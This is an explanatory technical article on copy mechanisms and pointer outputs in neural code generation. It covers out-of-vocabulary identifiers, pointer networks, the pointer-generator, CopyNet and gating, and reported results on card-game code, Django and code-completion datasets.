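# Copy mechanisms and pointer outputs in neural code generation

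## How code models choose tokens, and why new names are hard for them

A copy mechanism lets a neural network output a word by pointing to where it appears in the input, instead of choosing it from a fixed list. Researchers used copy mechanisms in translation and summarisation, and around 2016 they began building them into models that write computer programs. Choosing from a fixed list works poorly for code because programmers invent a name for almost every variable, function and class they write, and no list made in advance can hold all of those names. Most models now spell unfamiliar names from fragments of words instead, and the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can copy without a dedicated component.

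### From scores to tokens

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model reads and writes units called tokens. In older code models, a token was a whole item of source code, such as the keyword `return`, a bracket, or an identifier, which is the name a programmer gives to a variable, function or class. In current models, a token is usually a piece of a word. The model chooses each token from its vocabulary, a list that its designers fix before training starts.

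At every step the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of V tokens with scores z₁ to z_V, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

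With a toy vocabulary of `total`, `tax` and `return` and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every token in the vocabulary gets a nonzero probability. A token outside the vocabulary has no score, so the model can never output it.

The software around the model then picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process, called decoding, produces a whole function one token at a time, so each new token depends on the ones already written.

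Some models use two networks. An encoder reads the input, such as a function with a bug in it, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A decoder then writes the output, such as the repaired function, using those vectors as it goes. A left-to-right language model has no separate encoder, and its input at each step is all the text so far, including its own earlier output. In both designs, each step ends in a softmax over the vocabulary unless the model has a pointer.

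What connects the input to the next token in most of these models is attention. Recurrent networks, the usual choice for code before the Transformer, read one token at a time and fold everything they have read into a single vector of fixed size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Code Completion with Neural Attention and Pointer Networks*, point out how badly this suits programs, where a class may be declared many lines before its first use. Attention keeps a vector for each earlier position and lets the model look back at them. The model compares its current state with each stored vector, gets one score per position, and applies softmax to those scores. The result is a set of weights over the input that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, reduce the computation to its simplest form:

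a_i = α_i1 x₁ + α_i2 x₂ + … + α_ii x_i

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and α_ij is the weight that position i gives to it. Each weight is computed from a score, the dot product of the vectors at i and j, which is large when they are similar. A real Transformer first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and runs many of these computations in parallel. Li and colleagues' code model was a recurrent network that attended to its last 50 states.

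Attention weights range over positions in the input, but the output of attention is a weighted average of vectors, which only helps to set the scores of tokens in the vocabulary. A model can therefore put nearly all its attention on the right word and still be unable to output it if the vocabulary doesn't contain that word.

### A name the model cannot write

Take a two-line Python program:

```python
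def net_pay(my_salary, tax):
    return my_salary - tax
```

Suppose the vocabulary holds `def`, `return`, `tax` and the punctuation, but neither `net_pay` nor `my_salary`. Both names are then out-of-vocabulary, or OOV for short. The usual treatment replaces every OOV word with a single placeholder, UNK, for "unknown", before the model sees the text:

```python
def UNK(UNK, tax):
    return UNK - tax
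```

The function and its parameter have become the same symbol, so the model can no longer determine from the text which of them the second line refers to. Output has a similar problem. After `return`, a well-trained model can correctly predict a word outside its vocabulary by giving UNK a high probability, but this doesn't produce the name the programmer wanted, `my_salary`.

Li and colleagues show this happening with the name `employee_id`, which was outside their vocabulary. A plain LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over longer sequences, ranked the marker for an empty entry first, which was the most common value in the training data. The same network with attention gave UNK a large probability but could not produce the name itself. Confusion between unknown names is easier to fix than the inability to output them. *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary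 Identifiers in Deep Learning* (2020) replaces each unknown name with its own numbered stand-in, so that `my_y` becomes VAR1 and `my_x` becomes VAR2, and leaves familiar names such as `np` and `sin` unchanged. This keeps the two variables distinct, but the model loses any information contained in the letters of their names.

Counting UNK as a correct answer also inflates a model's test results. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, scored LSTMs on Java with and without credit for UNK. They used mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct token's position in the list of suggestions, so a correct token in second place scores 1/2. On projects that were not in the training data, the larger LSTM scored 67.9% with credit for UNK and 57.4% without it. A smaller LSTM that continued training on each test file after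 predicting it had a larger drop, from 82.0% to 63.8%.

### How many names are missing

Enlarging the vocabulary to cover more names takes more computation and memory. The work of computing a softmax grows in proportion to the vocabulary, and Babii, Janes and Robbes (2019), in *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning*, note that it can take up most of a language model's computation with as few as 10,000 words. The model must also store a vector for each word. At 512 numbers per word, a table for 11.6 million words would hold nearly 6 billion numbers. Most of those vectors would be of little use, because the network can learn little about a word that appears only a handful of times in training.

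Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, counted 11.6 million distinct words in a training set of 13,362 Java projects. A quarter of them occurred once, and 83% occurred ten times or fewer. Of the distinct words in a separate set of test projects, 42% appeared nowhere in the training data. When the vocabulary was cut to the 75,000 most frequent words, a size that a network of the time could handle, the share of missing words rose to 79%. Comments contribute some odd words, but removing them still left 10.8 million distinct words in the training data, and 78% of the test vocabulary was still missing from the shorter list.

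*Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling* (Allamanis and Sutton, 2013), an earlier study of the same collection of GitHub projects, used 264 million lines of Java for training. The held-out projects introduced on average 56 new identifiers per thousand lines. Names like `i` and `str` are common across projects, but a name like `requiredSnapshotScheduling` belongs to one project.

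The Java percentages from Karampatsis and colleagues are shares of distinct words, each counted once, so they do not mean that a model fails on four tokens out of five. If a file's only names are `i`, which occurs forty times, and `requiredSnapshotScheduling`, which occurs twice, a vocabulary that holds only `i` lacks half of the distinct names but under 5% of the occurrences. Li and colleagues counted occurrences in JavaScript and Python, using the syntax tree that a parser builds from each program. With a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent values, 7% of the nodes in the JavaScript trees and 11% of those in the Python trees had a value outside it. With only 1,000 values, the shares were 20% and 24%. These figures understate the problem for names, because many nodes are purely structural and have no text, and those all share one placeholder that every vocabulary includes.

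Splitting names into words helps only partly. Cvitkovic, Singh and Anandkumar (2018), in *Open Vocabulary Learning on Source Code with a Graph-Structured Cache*, split names such as `addItemToList` into words, but 28% of the variable names in their Java test set still contained a word outside the vocabulary.

### The missing name is often close by

A name that is rare across all of GitHub can be common within one function. Hellendoorn and Devanbu explain this by scope, the region of a program in which a name is valid. A programmer introduces a local variable, parameter or private method in one place and uses it several times there and nowhere else. Java also requires a declaration before any use, so any variable that is used appears at least twice. In Cvitkovic and colleagues' data, 78% of variables occurred more than twice and 33% more than four times. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big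 Code and Naturalness* (2017) calls this property localness.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) problem copying could solve. With a 1,000-value vocabulary, 20% of the JavaScript nodes were OOV, and 8% of all nodes were OOV but repeated a value from the previous 50 nodes. Copying from that window could therefore recover 40% of the missing values. With a 50,000-value vocabulary, the share was a little under 30% in both JavaScript and Python. Programs averaged about 1,000 nodes in JavaScript and 600 in Python, so a longer window should recover more. No window could recover them all, because, as Karampatsis and colleagues observe, reusing earlier words doesn't help when a new name first appears.

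Hellendoorn and Devanbu tried a much simpler cache model, which has no neural network but draws on more code than the LSTM. It counts which tokens have followed which in the current file, the surrounding directories and the rest of the project, and gives more weight to the nearest counts. They compared the two models in bits, where lower is better. A prediction scores 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and so on. They assigned the LSTM 17.63 bits for each word outside its vocabulary, roughly equivalent to a random guess among 200,000 words. On the tokens where the LSTM could output only UNK, the cache averaged about 0.72 bits, which corresponds to a probability of around 60% for the right word, so these words were often easy to predict from nearby code. On the remaining tokens the LSTM was better by about 0.23 bits. Mixing the two brought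 the average over all tokens to 1.25 bits, against 1.92 for the cache alone and 3.93 for the LSTM alone.

How far this local repetition sets code apart from ordinary prose is less settled. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that adding a cache to a simple counting model brought no improvement on English. But *Cacheback* (2025) cites speech-recognition work from the 1990s in which caches cut perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next word, by 38% to 50%. So English also repeats itself locally, though perhaps not in a way that every counting model can use.

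### Route and source

If a name missing from the vocabulary appears in the input, a network could output its position there and let ordinary software copy the text. A copy mechanism adds this option, so the model can produce a token either through the softmax over its fixed vocabulary (the vocabulary route) or by pointing to a position in the input (the pointer route). A learned number, the gate, divides the probability between the two routes.

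Copying means reproducing text from the model's current input, by any mechanism. Recall, which much of the literature calls memorisation, means reproducing text from the training data that is not in the current input. Much of what a model writes is instead a new combination of familiar parts.

A model can copy without a pointer. Suppose `total` is in the vocabulary, and the model has just read `total = price * count` and then `return`. Attention puts a large weight on the position of `total`, the blended vector raises the score of the vocabulary entry `total`, and the softmax picks that entry from the vocabulary. Even a network without attention can copy to some degree because, as Hellendoorn and Devanbu note, an LSTM carries local information in its internal state. Such models could not copy a name missing from their vocabulary until they could spell any name from subword units, which are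 fragments such as "Node".

A model also chooses tokens from its vocabulary when it recalls a fact. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and the model answers "Charles" and then "Darwin". A pointer could not have produced that answer, because it can only select tokens from the input and neither word is in the question. Pointers can still help write new expressions. For example, a model can point at `total`, choose a minus sign from the vocabulary and point at `tax`, and the resulting expression may not exist anywhere else.

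Anyone who can inspect the network can see which route a token took. The token's source is harder to establish. A single `i` in a loop could have come from the input or the training data, so the question only makes sense for longer stretches of text, and even a long stretch may appear in both. To find out which one the model relied on, a researcher has to change the input. If the prompt contains a well-known function with one variable renamed, a model that is copying will write the new name, while a model that is drawing on its training data will tend to write the old one.

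## How a pointer output works

A pointer output has one entry for each position in the input, whereas an ordinary softmax has one for each token in the vocabulary. The earliest pointer models used only positions. Later ones also used a vocabulary, so they could write words that don't appear in the input.

### Attention weights as the output

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) introduced the pointer network for geometry problems. One was finding the convex hull of a list of points in a plane, which consists of the points that a rubber band stretched around them all would touch. The answer is a list of positions in the input, such as 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 2 for an input of ten points. A standard encoder-decoder network chooses each output from a fixed set, so a separate network would have to be trained for each number of points.

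Their network gives each input position j a score by comparing the encoder's vector for that position, e_j, with the decoder's current state, d:

u_j = vᵀ tanh(W₁e_j + W₂d)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, v is a learned vector, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax over the scores then gives one weight per position, a_j. Ordinary attention computes the same weights and uses them to average the encoder's vectors. The pointer network instead treats a_j as the probability that the answer is position j. Because there is one weight per position, the same network accepts an input of any length.

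A pointer network's accuracy depends on the length of the input. After training on inputs of 5 to 50 points, the network found the exact convex hull for 69.6% of 50-point inputs. An LSTM trained only on 50-point inputs was right on 1.9%, and an LSTM with attention on 38.9%. At 500 points the pointer network's exact accuracy fell to 1.3%, although its polygons still covered 99.2% of the correct area.

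Averaging vectors can also produce an answer that is nowhere in the input. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that attends equally to "January" and "March". Their average may lie closest to the vector for "February", so the softmax over the vocabulary may favour that word. A pointer could only choose "January" or "March". *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) explains that training differs too. Each pointing step has a correct position to learn from, whereas attention weights have no correct values because the training loss depends only on the prediction that follows from them.

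A pointer can also find a name that the encoder has read only as UNK. In the earlier example `def UNK(UNK, tax)`, the function name and the first parameter are both UNK, but the encoder's vector for each position also reflects the surrounding tokens. One UNK follows `def` and the other follows a bracket, so their vectors differ. Software then copies the real spelling from the chosen position in the original source. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, used this to put rare names into summaries of news articles.

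A pointer network gives all of the probability to input positions, so every word outside the input has a probability of zero. This suits the convex hull problem, where the answer always consists of input points, but not code. Suppose the network has read `def net_pay(my_salary, tax): return my_salary` and must write the next token, a minus sign. The input contains no minus sign, so the network can't produce one. Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016) observe in *Pointing the Unknown Words* that a pointer network must always point.

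### Adding a vocabulary

A copy mechanism keeps the pointer and restores the vocabulary. The simplest version to write down is the pointer-generator, which See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built to summarise news articles. At each step it computes a probability for every vocabulary word, P_vocab(w), and an attention weight for every input position, a_i. The gate g combines them:

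P(w) = g · P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) · (sum of a_i over every position i that holds w)

For an OOV word, P_vocab(w) is zero, so the whole probability comes from the pointer. If a word is missing from the input, the sum is zero and the whole probability comes from the vocabulary. A word found in both places gets probability from both. The model can therefore output any word in the vocabulary or the input. See and colleagues call this combined list the extended vocabulary, and it changes with every document.

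The gate is itself a small computation, repeated at each step:

g = σ(w_h · h + w_s · s + w_x · x + b)

Here h is the attention-weighted average of the encoder's vectors, s is the decoder's state and x is the vector for the previous token. The weights w_h, w_s and w_x and the number b are learned. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The pointer reuses attention weights that the model already computes, so it added only 1,153 learned numbers to a network of 21.5 million. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) describes the same kind of gate in models that fix bugs, computed from the decoder's state and the previous token.

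CopyNet, which Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, introduced a year before the pointer-generator, has no separate gate. It computes a generate score G(w) for each vocabulary entry, including UNK, and a copy score C(i) for each input position. One softmax covers both sets:

P(w) = [exp(G(w)) + sum of exp(C(i)) over every position i that holds w] / Z

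Z is the sum of all the exponentiated generate and copy scores. The G term drops out for an OOV word in the input, and the C terms drop out for a word missing from the input. The vocabulary's share of Z acts as a gate, but it changes whenever any score changes. If the exponentiated generate scores add up to 3 and the copy scores to 7, the vocabulary has 30% of the probability. If the input then gains a position with an exponentiated score of 5, Z rises to 15 and the vocabulary's share falls to 20%. In a pointer-generator, the extra position would take attention from other positions without changing the vocabulary's share, unless the gate also changed.

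See and colleagues preferred an explicit gate because it raises or lowers the probability of all copied words together. They saw little need for CopyNet's separate copy scores because attention weights serve a very similar purpose and the simpler design worked well enough.

Reproducing a longer passage takes several copying steps in a row. To help with this, CopyNet feeds the encoder's vector for each copied word's position into the next step. The vector carries information about location, which helps the decoder move on to the following word. Gu and colleagues tested CopyNet on made-up transformation rules, in which the model had to reproduce random strings of up to 15 symbols. On rules that required writing the string twice, CopyNet's output was exactly right 98.3% of the time, against 22.3% for a recurrent network with attention and 1.5% for one without. The other networks could have written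 every symbol, since the strings used symbols from the models' 1,000-symbol vocabulary, but they had difficulty reproducing the sequence exactly. A pointer makes this easier even when no word is OOV.

Li and colleagues used yet another combination for code completion. Their model scales the two sets of probabilities by the gate and places them side by side in one long list:

[ g · P_vocab ; (1 − g) · a ]

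With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 50 earlier positions, the list has about 50,050 entries. The model picks the highest-scoring entry. If it is a vocabulary entry, the model writes that token, and if it is a position, the model copies the token found there. Gulcehre and colleagues had already used this design for translation and summarisation. The design never adds the scores of entries together, so three occurrences of a name remain three separate candidates. A word that appears in both the vocabulary and the input is also split between the two parts of the list, which is why Merity and colleagues don't count the design as a true mixture.

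Merity and colleagues computed the gate inside the pointer. They added one extra entry, called a sentinel, to the list of positions before the softmax, and the probability assigned to the sentinel becomes g. They reasoned that a recurrent network's fixed-size state can't reliably record which of several hundred recent words the pointer can still reach. With a sentinel, the match between the current state and those words directly affects the gate.

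### Soft and hard switches

With a soft switch, each word's probability is a weighted sum of its vocabulary and pointer probabilities. A hard switch takes the output from only one of the two. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) classes CopyNet and the pointer-generator as soft, and the models of Gulcehre and colleagues and Nallapati and colleagues as hard. In Nallapati and colleagues' model, the decoder writes a vocabulary word when the switch is on and copies from the input position with the most attention when it is off. Listing the vocabulary and pointer probabilities side by side is less strict. The gate can take any value between 0 and 1, and a strong candidate can win even when the gate favors the other source, but the winning entry still comes from only one source.

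The choice can change the output. Suppose a model is completing the last line of this Java fragment:

```java
String masterNode = startMaster();
String nonMasterNode = startDataNode();
ensureStable(nonMasterNode);
blockTraffic(nonMasterNode);
restart(
```

The correct next token is `nonMasterNode`. Both `nonMasterNode` and `masterNode` are outside the vocabulary. In this example, whose numbers are invented for illustration, the three occurrences of `nonMasterNode` receive attention weights of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.11, in text order, and the single occurrence of `masterNode` receives 0.26. Other positions share the remaining 0.19. The most probable vocabulary token is `this`, with probability 0.40, and it does not appear in the input.

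With g = 0.3, the pointer has 0.7 of the probability. The soft switch adds up the attention on the three occurrences of `nonMasterNode`, which gives it 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385. `masterNode` gets 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.182 and `this` gets 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the model writes the right name. The side-by-side list compares each occurrence separately. The best entry for `nonMasterNode` is 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.168, below the 0.182 for `masterNode`, so the model picks the wrong variable even though more than half of the attention was on the right one.

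The gate can also outweigh the attention. With g = 0.8, `this` scores 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, while `nonMasterNode` scores only 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 even after summing. Under the soft switch, `this` overtakes `nonMasterNode` once g passes about 0.58. Between these settings, the three rules can give three different answers:

| Gate g | Soft switch (sum of occurrences) | Side-by-side list (best single entry) | Strict hard switch (the more probable route) |
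|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | `nonMasterNode`, 0.385 | `masterNode`, 0.182 | `masterNode` |
| 0.45 | `nonMasterNode`, 0.303 | `this`, 0.180 | `masterNode` |
| 0.80 | `this`, 0.320 | `this`, 0.320 | `this` |

At g = 0.45, the strict switch uses the pointer because it is the more probable route, and selects the position with the most attention. With the side-by-side list, the model outputs `this`, whose score of 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 is larger than the scaled attention weight of any single position.

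A trained gate's behaviour depends heavily on its training data. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) recorded a pointer-generator's gate value at every output word. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries reuse much of the article's wording, the gate averaged 0.204. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries with more original wording, the same design had an average gate of 0.828 and pointed mainly for proper names and quotations. On both collections the gate tended to favour whichever source had the more certain probabilities. It usually fell as the vocabulary's probabilities became more uncertain, with a correlation of −0.47 on CNN and Daily Mail and −0.55 on XSum.

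Wilber and colleagues then forced the gate to higher values in the CNN and Daily Mail model. In one example, the article reported that a footballer had scored six goals. With the gate held at 0.75 or above, one sentence of the summary gave him three. With the gate fixed at 1, which disabled the pointer, the summary opened with a match that the article didn't mention. The model still attended to the article in both cases. Its accuracy had depended largely on the pointer, though this was a test on news and only a few examples illustrate it.

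A high gate doesn't always mean new text. Full stops came almost entirely from the vocabulary, with an average gate of 0.915 for sentence-final tokens, but 52% of the five-word sequences ending in such punctuation also appeared in the article. The model was often continuing a copied passage through the vocabulary, so the gate alone doesn't measure how much of an output repeats the input.

### What training rewards

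Training adjusts a model to give the correct next token a higher probability. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln P(w), where w is the correct token. The loss is 0 when P(w) is 1 and grows as P(w) falls. With a copy mechanism, the designer must also decide what counts as correct when the model can produce the same token in several ways.

A soft switch needs no labels for whether each word was generated or copied, because the loss depends only on the total probability the model gives the correct word. For example, the loop variable `i` is common enough to be in any vocabulary and is often in the input too. Suppose the vocabulary gives it 0.6, its occurrences in the input have a total attention of 0.3, and the gate g is 0.5. Then P(`i`) is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the loss is 0.80. Training can reduce the loss by raising either probability or by shifting the gate toward the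 larger one.

The direction in which the gate moves follows from the formula. Write A(w) for the total attention on occurrences of w. The rate at which ln P(w) changes with g is

(P_vocab(w) − A(w)) / P(w)

Training raises the gate when the vocabulary gives the correct word more probability than the pointer does, and lowers it otherwise. It always pushes the gate towards the pointer if the correct word is in the input but is OOV, since P_vocab(w) is zero, and towards the vocabulary if the word is missing from the input. This is consistent with the tendency Wilber and colleagues measured. CopyNet also learns without labels for its two modes. According to Gu and colleagues, training tends to favour copying whenever the correct word is in the source, and one mode dominates in most cases.

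Hard switches usually need a label for which route to take. Nallapati and colleagues trained their model to point only when the correct word was OOV and to use the vocabulary otherwise. Gulcehre and colleagues did the same for translation, and Li and colleagues for code. In Li and colleagues' model, the loop variable `i` would count as correct only through its vocabulary entry. With the same numbers as before, its probability would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, for a loss of 1.20. The attention on `i` would add nothing to that probability, even though copying `i` would have produced the right token.

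See and colleagues object that restricting the pointer to OOV words prevents it from helping with words that are rare but still in the vocabulary. In one summary, their baseline without a pointer replaced the uncommon word "thwart" with "destabilize", which reversed the meaning of the sentence, although both words were in its vocabulary. A small experiment by Gulcehre and colleagues supports the same concern. They trained networks to pick out the rarest word in a sequence of seven, drawn from a list of 600. A softmax over all 600 words had an error rate of 48.2%, compared with 17.4% when a pointer handled the 60 rarest words and a softmax handled the other 540. Neither result compares a soft switch with a hard one, though, since a designer can also assign rare words to a pointer by removing them from the vocabulary.

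When a name occurs several times, the training label for pointing has to specify one position. Nallapati and colleagues chose the first occurrence in the document, as did Gulcehre and colleagues in their summarisation data. Li and colleagues chose the last occurrence in the window, which is closest to the point of prediction. The pointer-generator, CopyNet and Merity and colleagues' model instead add up the probabilities of all the occurrences.

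In the `nonMasterNode` example with g = 0.3, the same attention weights give different losses depending on which occurrences count. Adding all the occurrences gives a probability of 0.385 and a loss of 0.95. Counting only the first gives 0.168 and 1.78, and counting only the last gives 0.077 and 2.56. Training with a single label therefore pushes attention towards one position, even when the model already attends to the right name. A model trained this way should spread its attention less than the example assumes, so the side-by-side list would make the `masterNode` mistake less often. Summing the occurrences does not create this pressure, and See and colleagues observed that their pointer often attended to several occurrences of a word while copying it. Choosing the single best position would therefore be a poor way to read that model's output.

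Merity and colleagues argue for summing the probabilities of all occurrences of a word. Suppose an article contains the sentences "President Obama discussed the economy" and "President Obama then flew to Prague". Either "Obama" answers the question of which president the article is about, but only the second has the right context for the question of who flew to Prague. A fixed rule such as "always the first" would sometimes train the model to look at the wrong sentence. Summing lets the model use whichever occurrence fits. In code, every occurrence copies the same spelling, so summing does not harm the generated text.

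Some words are in neither the vocabulary nor the input. Gulcehre and colleagues' model learns to output UNK for them. Li and colleagues set the loss to zero for such tokens, so their model doesn't learn to predict UNK, and they count every such token as an error in testing. Allamanis, Peng and Sutton (2016), in *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*, addressed a related problem in an early copy mechanism for Java, where a model could get credit for predicting UNK when it could have copied the word. They multiplied the credit for such predictions by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the model gained almost nothing by predicting UNK instead of copying.

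Even a well-trained gate can behave differently in use than in training. During training, See and colleagues' model saw the correct previous word at every step, and its gate rose from about 0.30 to 0.53. When the model wrote summaries from its own previous words, the gate averaged 0.17. The model copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for human-written summaries. See and colleagues think the lack of word-by-word guidance probably explains the difference in the gate.

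### What a pointer cannot do

A pointer can only copy names that appear in its input, which is often shorter than the program. *SequenceR* (Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that repairs single lines of Java and cuts long files to a fixed size around the faulty line. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and a faulty line of 100 tokens in the middle of a 5,000-token file, it keeps 600 tokens before the line and 300 after it. The pointer can't copy the name of a variable declared outside those 1,000 tokens unless the name also appears inside them. To save space, SequenceR first removes the bodies of the other methods in the class but keeps their signatures and the class's variables, which are likely sources of names for the repair.

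A model can form new names if it copies parts of identifiers instead of whole ones. Allamanis and colleagues' model splits every identifier into words, then predicts a Java method's name from its body. It can copy `render` from the body, take `should` from its vocabulary and join them into `shouldRender`, even if that name appears nowhere in the code. In their data, about 35% of the words in method names also appeared in the method's body. The model still can't produce a word that is missing from both the body and the vocabulary.

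A pointer copies a name exactly, so the spelling is preserved, but the name may be the wrong one. The formulas include no check that a variable has the right type or is still in scope, and the attention weight on a position measures only how well it matches the decoder's state. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights in their pointer with random ones, the model did slightly worse than the same network without a pointer.

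In code, a wrong copy can also be harder to notice than a missing name. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model writes `if (i < int)` instead of `if (i < num_cars)`, and the compiler rejects it. But in the Java fragment above, `restart(masterNode)` would compile, since both variables are strings, and restart the wrong machine.

In program repair, the input includes the bug. Chen and colleagues give the example of a class whose `increment` method contains the line `return bar-1;`. A pointer could copy every token of that line correctly and still leave the bug in place. The repair needs a plus sign, which appears nowhere in the class, so the model has to take it from the vocabulary.

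## What copying added to code completion and repair

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built copy mechanisms into networks that wrote code from descriptions, completed unfinished programs and repaired bugs. Large Transformer models that spell names from subword units have since replaced these systems, although a 2022 survey of program repair by Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury still ended by describing the combination of repair with such models as a future prospect. The effect of copying is easier to measure in the older systems because their pointer is a separate part that a researcher can remove before retraining the network.

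### From trading cards to code

In *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (2016), Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues trained a network to write the program for a trading card from the text on the card. Open-source versions of two card games, Magic the Gathering and Hearthstone, keep the code for each card in its own file, so each card gives a description and a matching program. The dataset had 13,297 Magic cards in Java and 665 Hearthstone cards in Python.

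A Hearthstone card has fields with a single value, such as its cost, and text fields, such as its name and description. The card's code repeats much of this. Divine Favor costs 3, and its Python class contains the number 3 and uses the card's name both as the class name and in the constructor, the code that sets up the card. The card's effect is harder to generate. According to the description, the player draws cards until they have as many as their opponent. The code subtracts the size of one hand from the other and draws that many cards. The subtraction isn't in the description, so the network has to learn it from other cards.

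The network has several predictors, each a different way of writing the next piece of code. One writes a single character. Each single-value field has a predictor that writes out the whole field, and each text field has a pointer that copies one of its words. At every step, a softmax gives each predictor a probability.

The training data contains only the finished code, with no labels for which predictor should generate each piece. Take the line `init('Tirion Fordring', 8, 6, 6)`, from a card that costs 8 and has 6 attack and 6 health. The network can copy "Tirion" and "Fordring" or generate either one character by character. It can generate the 8 or copy it from the cost. It can generate each 6 or copy it from the attack or the health, since both are 6. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 ways to produce the line. Ling and colleagues train the network to increase the line's total probability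 over all of them.

For illustration, suppose the network gives the name pointer a probability of 0.5, and the pointer gives "Tirion" 0.8. Copying the word then has a probability of 0.4. To spell it, the network must choose the character predictor six times and pick the right letter each time. If the predictor has a probability of 0.5 and the right letter 0.6 at each step, spelling the word has a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. The total is 0.4007, and copying accounts for 99.8% of it. Training strengthens each way of writing the word in proportion to its share of the total, so nearly all of the adjustment goes to the pointer. The character predictor can then specialise in things like keywords.

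The average Magic card has 1,080 characters of code, so listing every combination of predictors for a whole card would be impossible. The network avoids this because it takes its own output as input one character at a time, whichever predictor produced it. Its state after "Tirion" is the same whether it copied the word or generated it character by character. The training program can therefore keep one running total for each position in the text, adding the contribution of every predictor that could have finished a piece there.

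The full network's code exactly matched the programmers' code for 4.8% of the Magic test cards and 4.5% of the Hearthstone test cards (three of 66). Without the pointers, it matched none in either game. The third test used 1,805 lines from Django, a Python web framework, each with an English description. Accuracy was 62.3% with the pointers and 40.8% without them, which is much stronger evidence than the Hearthstone result.

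Copying helped because it is less error-prone than spelling a name out character by character. A network that gets each character right 99% of the time will misspell a 15-character name about one time in seven. The gain didn't come from being able to write out-of-vocabulary names, because a network that writes single characters can already write any name.

Most of this difference disappeared in the BLEU scores that Ling and colleagues also reported. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of tokens the output shares with the correct answer. A program that returned the code of the most similar training card got no Hearthstone cards right but scored 62.5, against 65.6 for the full network. Cards share a lot of standard code, which raises the BLEU score of wrong answers.

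The network's successes also depended on similar cards in the training data. It got Madder Bomber right because the training set contained Mad Bomber, which has the same effect but deals 3 damage instead of 6. For Preparation, it filled in the card's properties correctly but then wrote an unrelated effect that set a minion's attack to 3, a number it had copied correctly from the card.

*A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (2017) describes a system that raised accuracy on two of the same datasets, to 16.2% on Hearthstone and 71.6% on Django. It builds a syntax tree by applying the rules of Python's grammar, then fills in names and values from a fixed vocabulary or by copying. Removing only the copy mechanism cut accuracy to 3.0% and 32.3%. The loss on Django was larger than in the 2016 experiment, probably because this model couldn't fall back on spelling names by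 character.

A much cruder form of copying also helped. One of the competing systems in the 2017 comparison writes UNK for any word outside its vocabulary. Replacing each UNK with a word from the input after the network had finished raised the system's accuracy on Hearthstone from 1.5% to 13.6%. The gain was smaller on Django, where the input describes a single line of code, and accuracy rose from 28.9% to 39.4%.

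The 2017 model's pointer also failed to copy a variable name into the correct position in 30 of 100 sampled Django lines that the model got wrong.

### Completing JavaScript and Python

In code completion, a copy mechanism copies from the program written so far. Li and colleagues used 150,000 JavaScript files and 150,000 Python files from GitHub, training on 100,000 in each language and testing on the other 50,000. Their model went through each file's syntax tree and predicted the value at every node from the nodes before it, making 53 million test predictions in JavaScript and 30 million in Python. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

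They used vocabularies of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 values to vary the number of missing names. The most the pointer could add is the share of nodes whose out-of-vocabulary value also appeared in the 50-node window. The last column of the table is the actual gain divided by this maximum.

| Data and vocabulary size | OOV values | OOV but within the window | Accuracy without pointer | Accuracy with pointer | Share of possible gain |
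|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, 1,000 | 20% | 8% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 19% |
| JavaScript, 10,000 | 11% | 3.7% | 78.1% | 78.9% | 22% |
| JavaScript, 50,000 | 7% | 2% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 20% |
| Python, 1,000 | 24% | 9.3% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 16% |
| Python, 10,000 | 16% | 5.2% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 10% |
| Python, 50,000 | 11% | 3.2% | 69.8% | 70.1% | 9% |

With a vocabulary of 1,000 values in JavaScript, a perfect pointer would have added 8 percentage points, and the real one added 1.5. In the other settings, the real pointer added between a tenth and a fifth of the possible gain. The figures for the largest vocabularies are rough, because a reported gain of 0.3 points could have been 0.2 or 0.4 before rounding.

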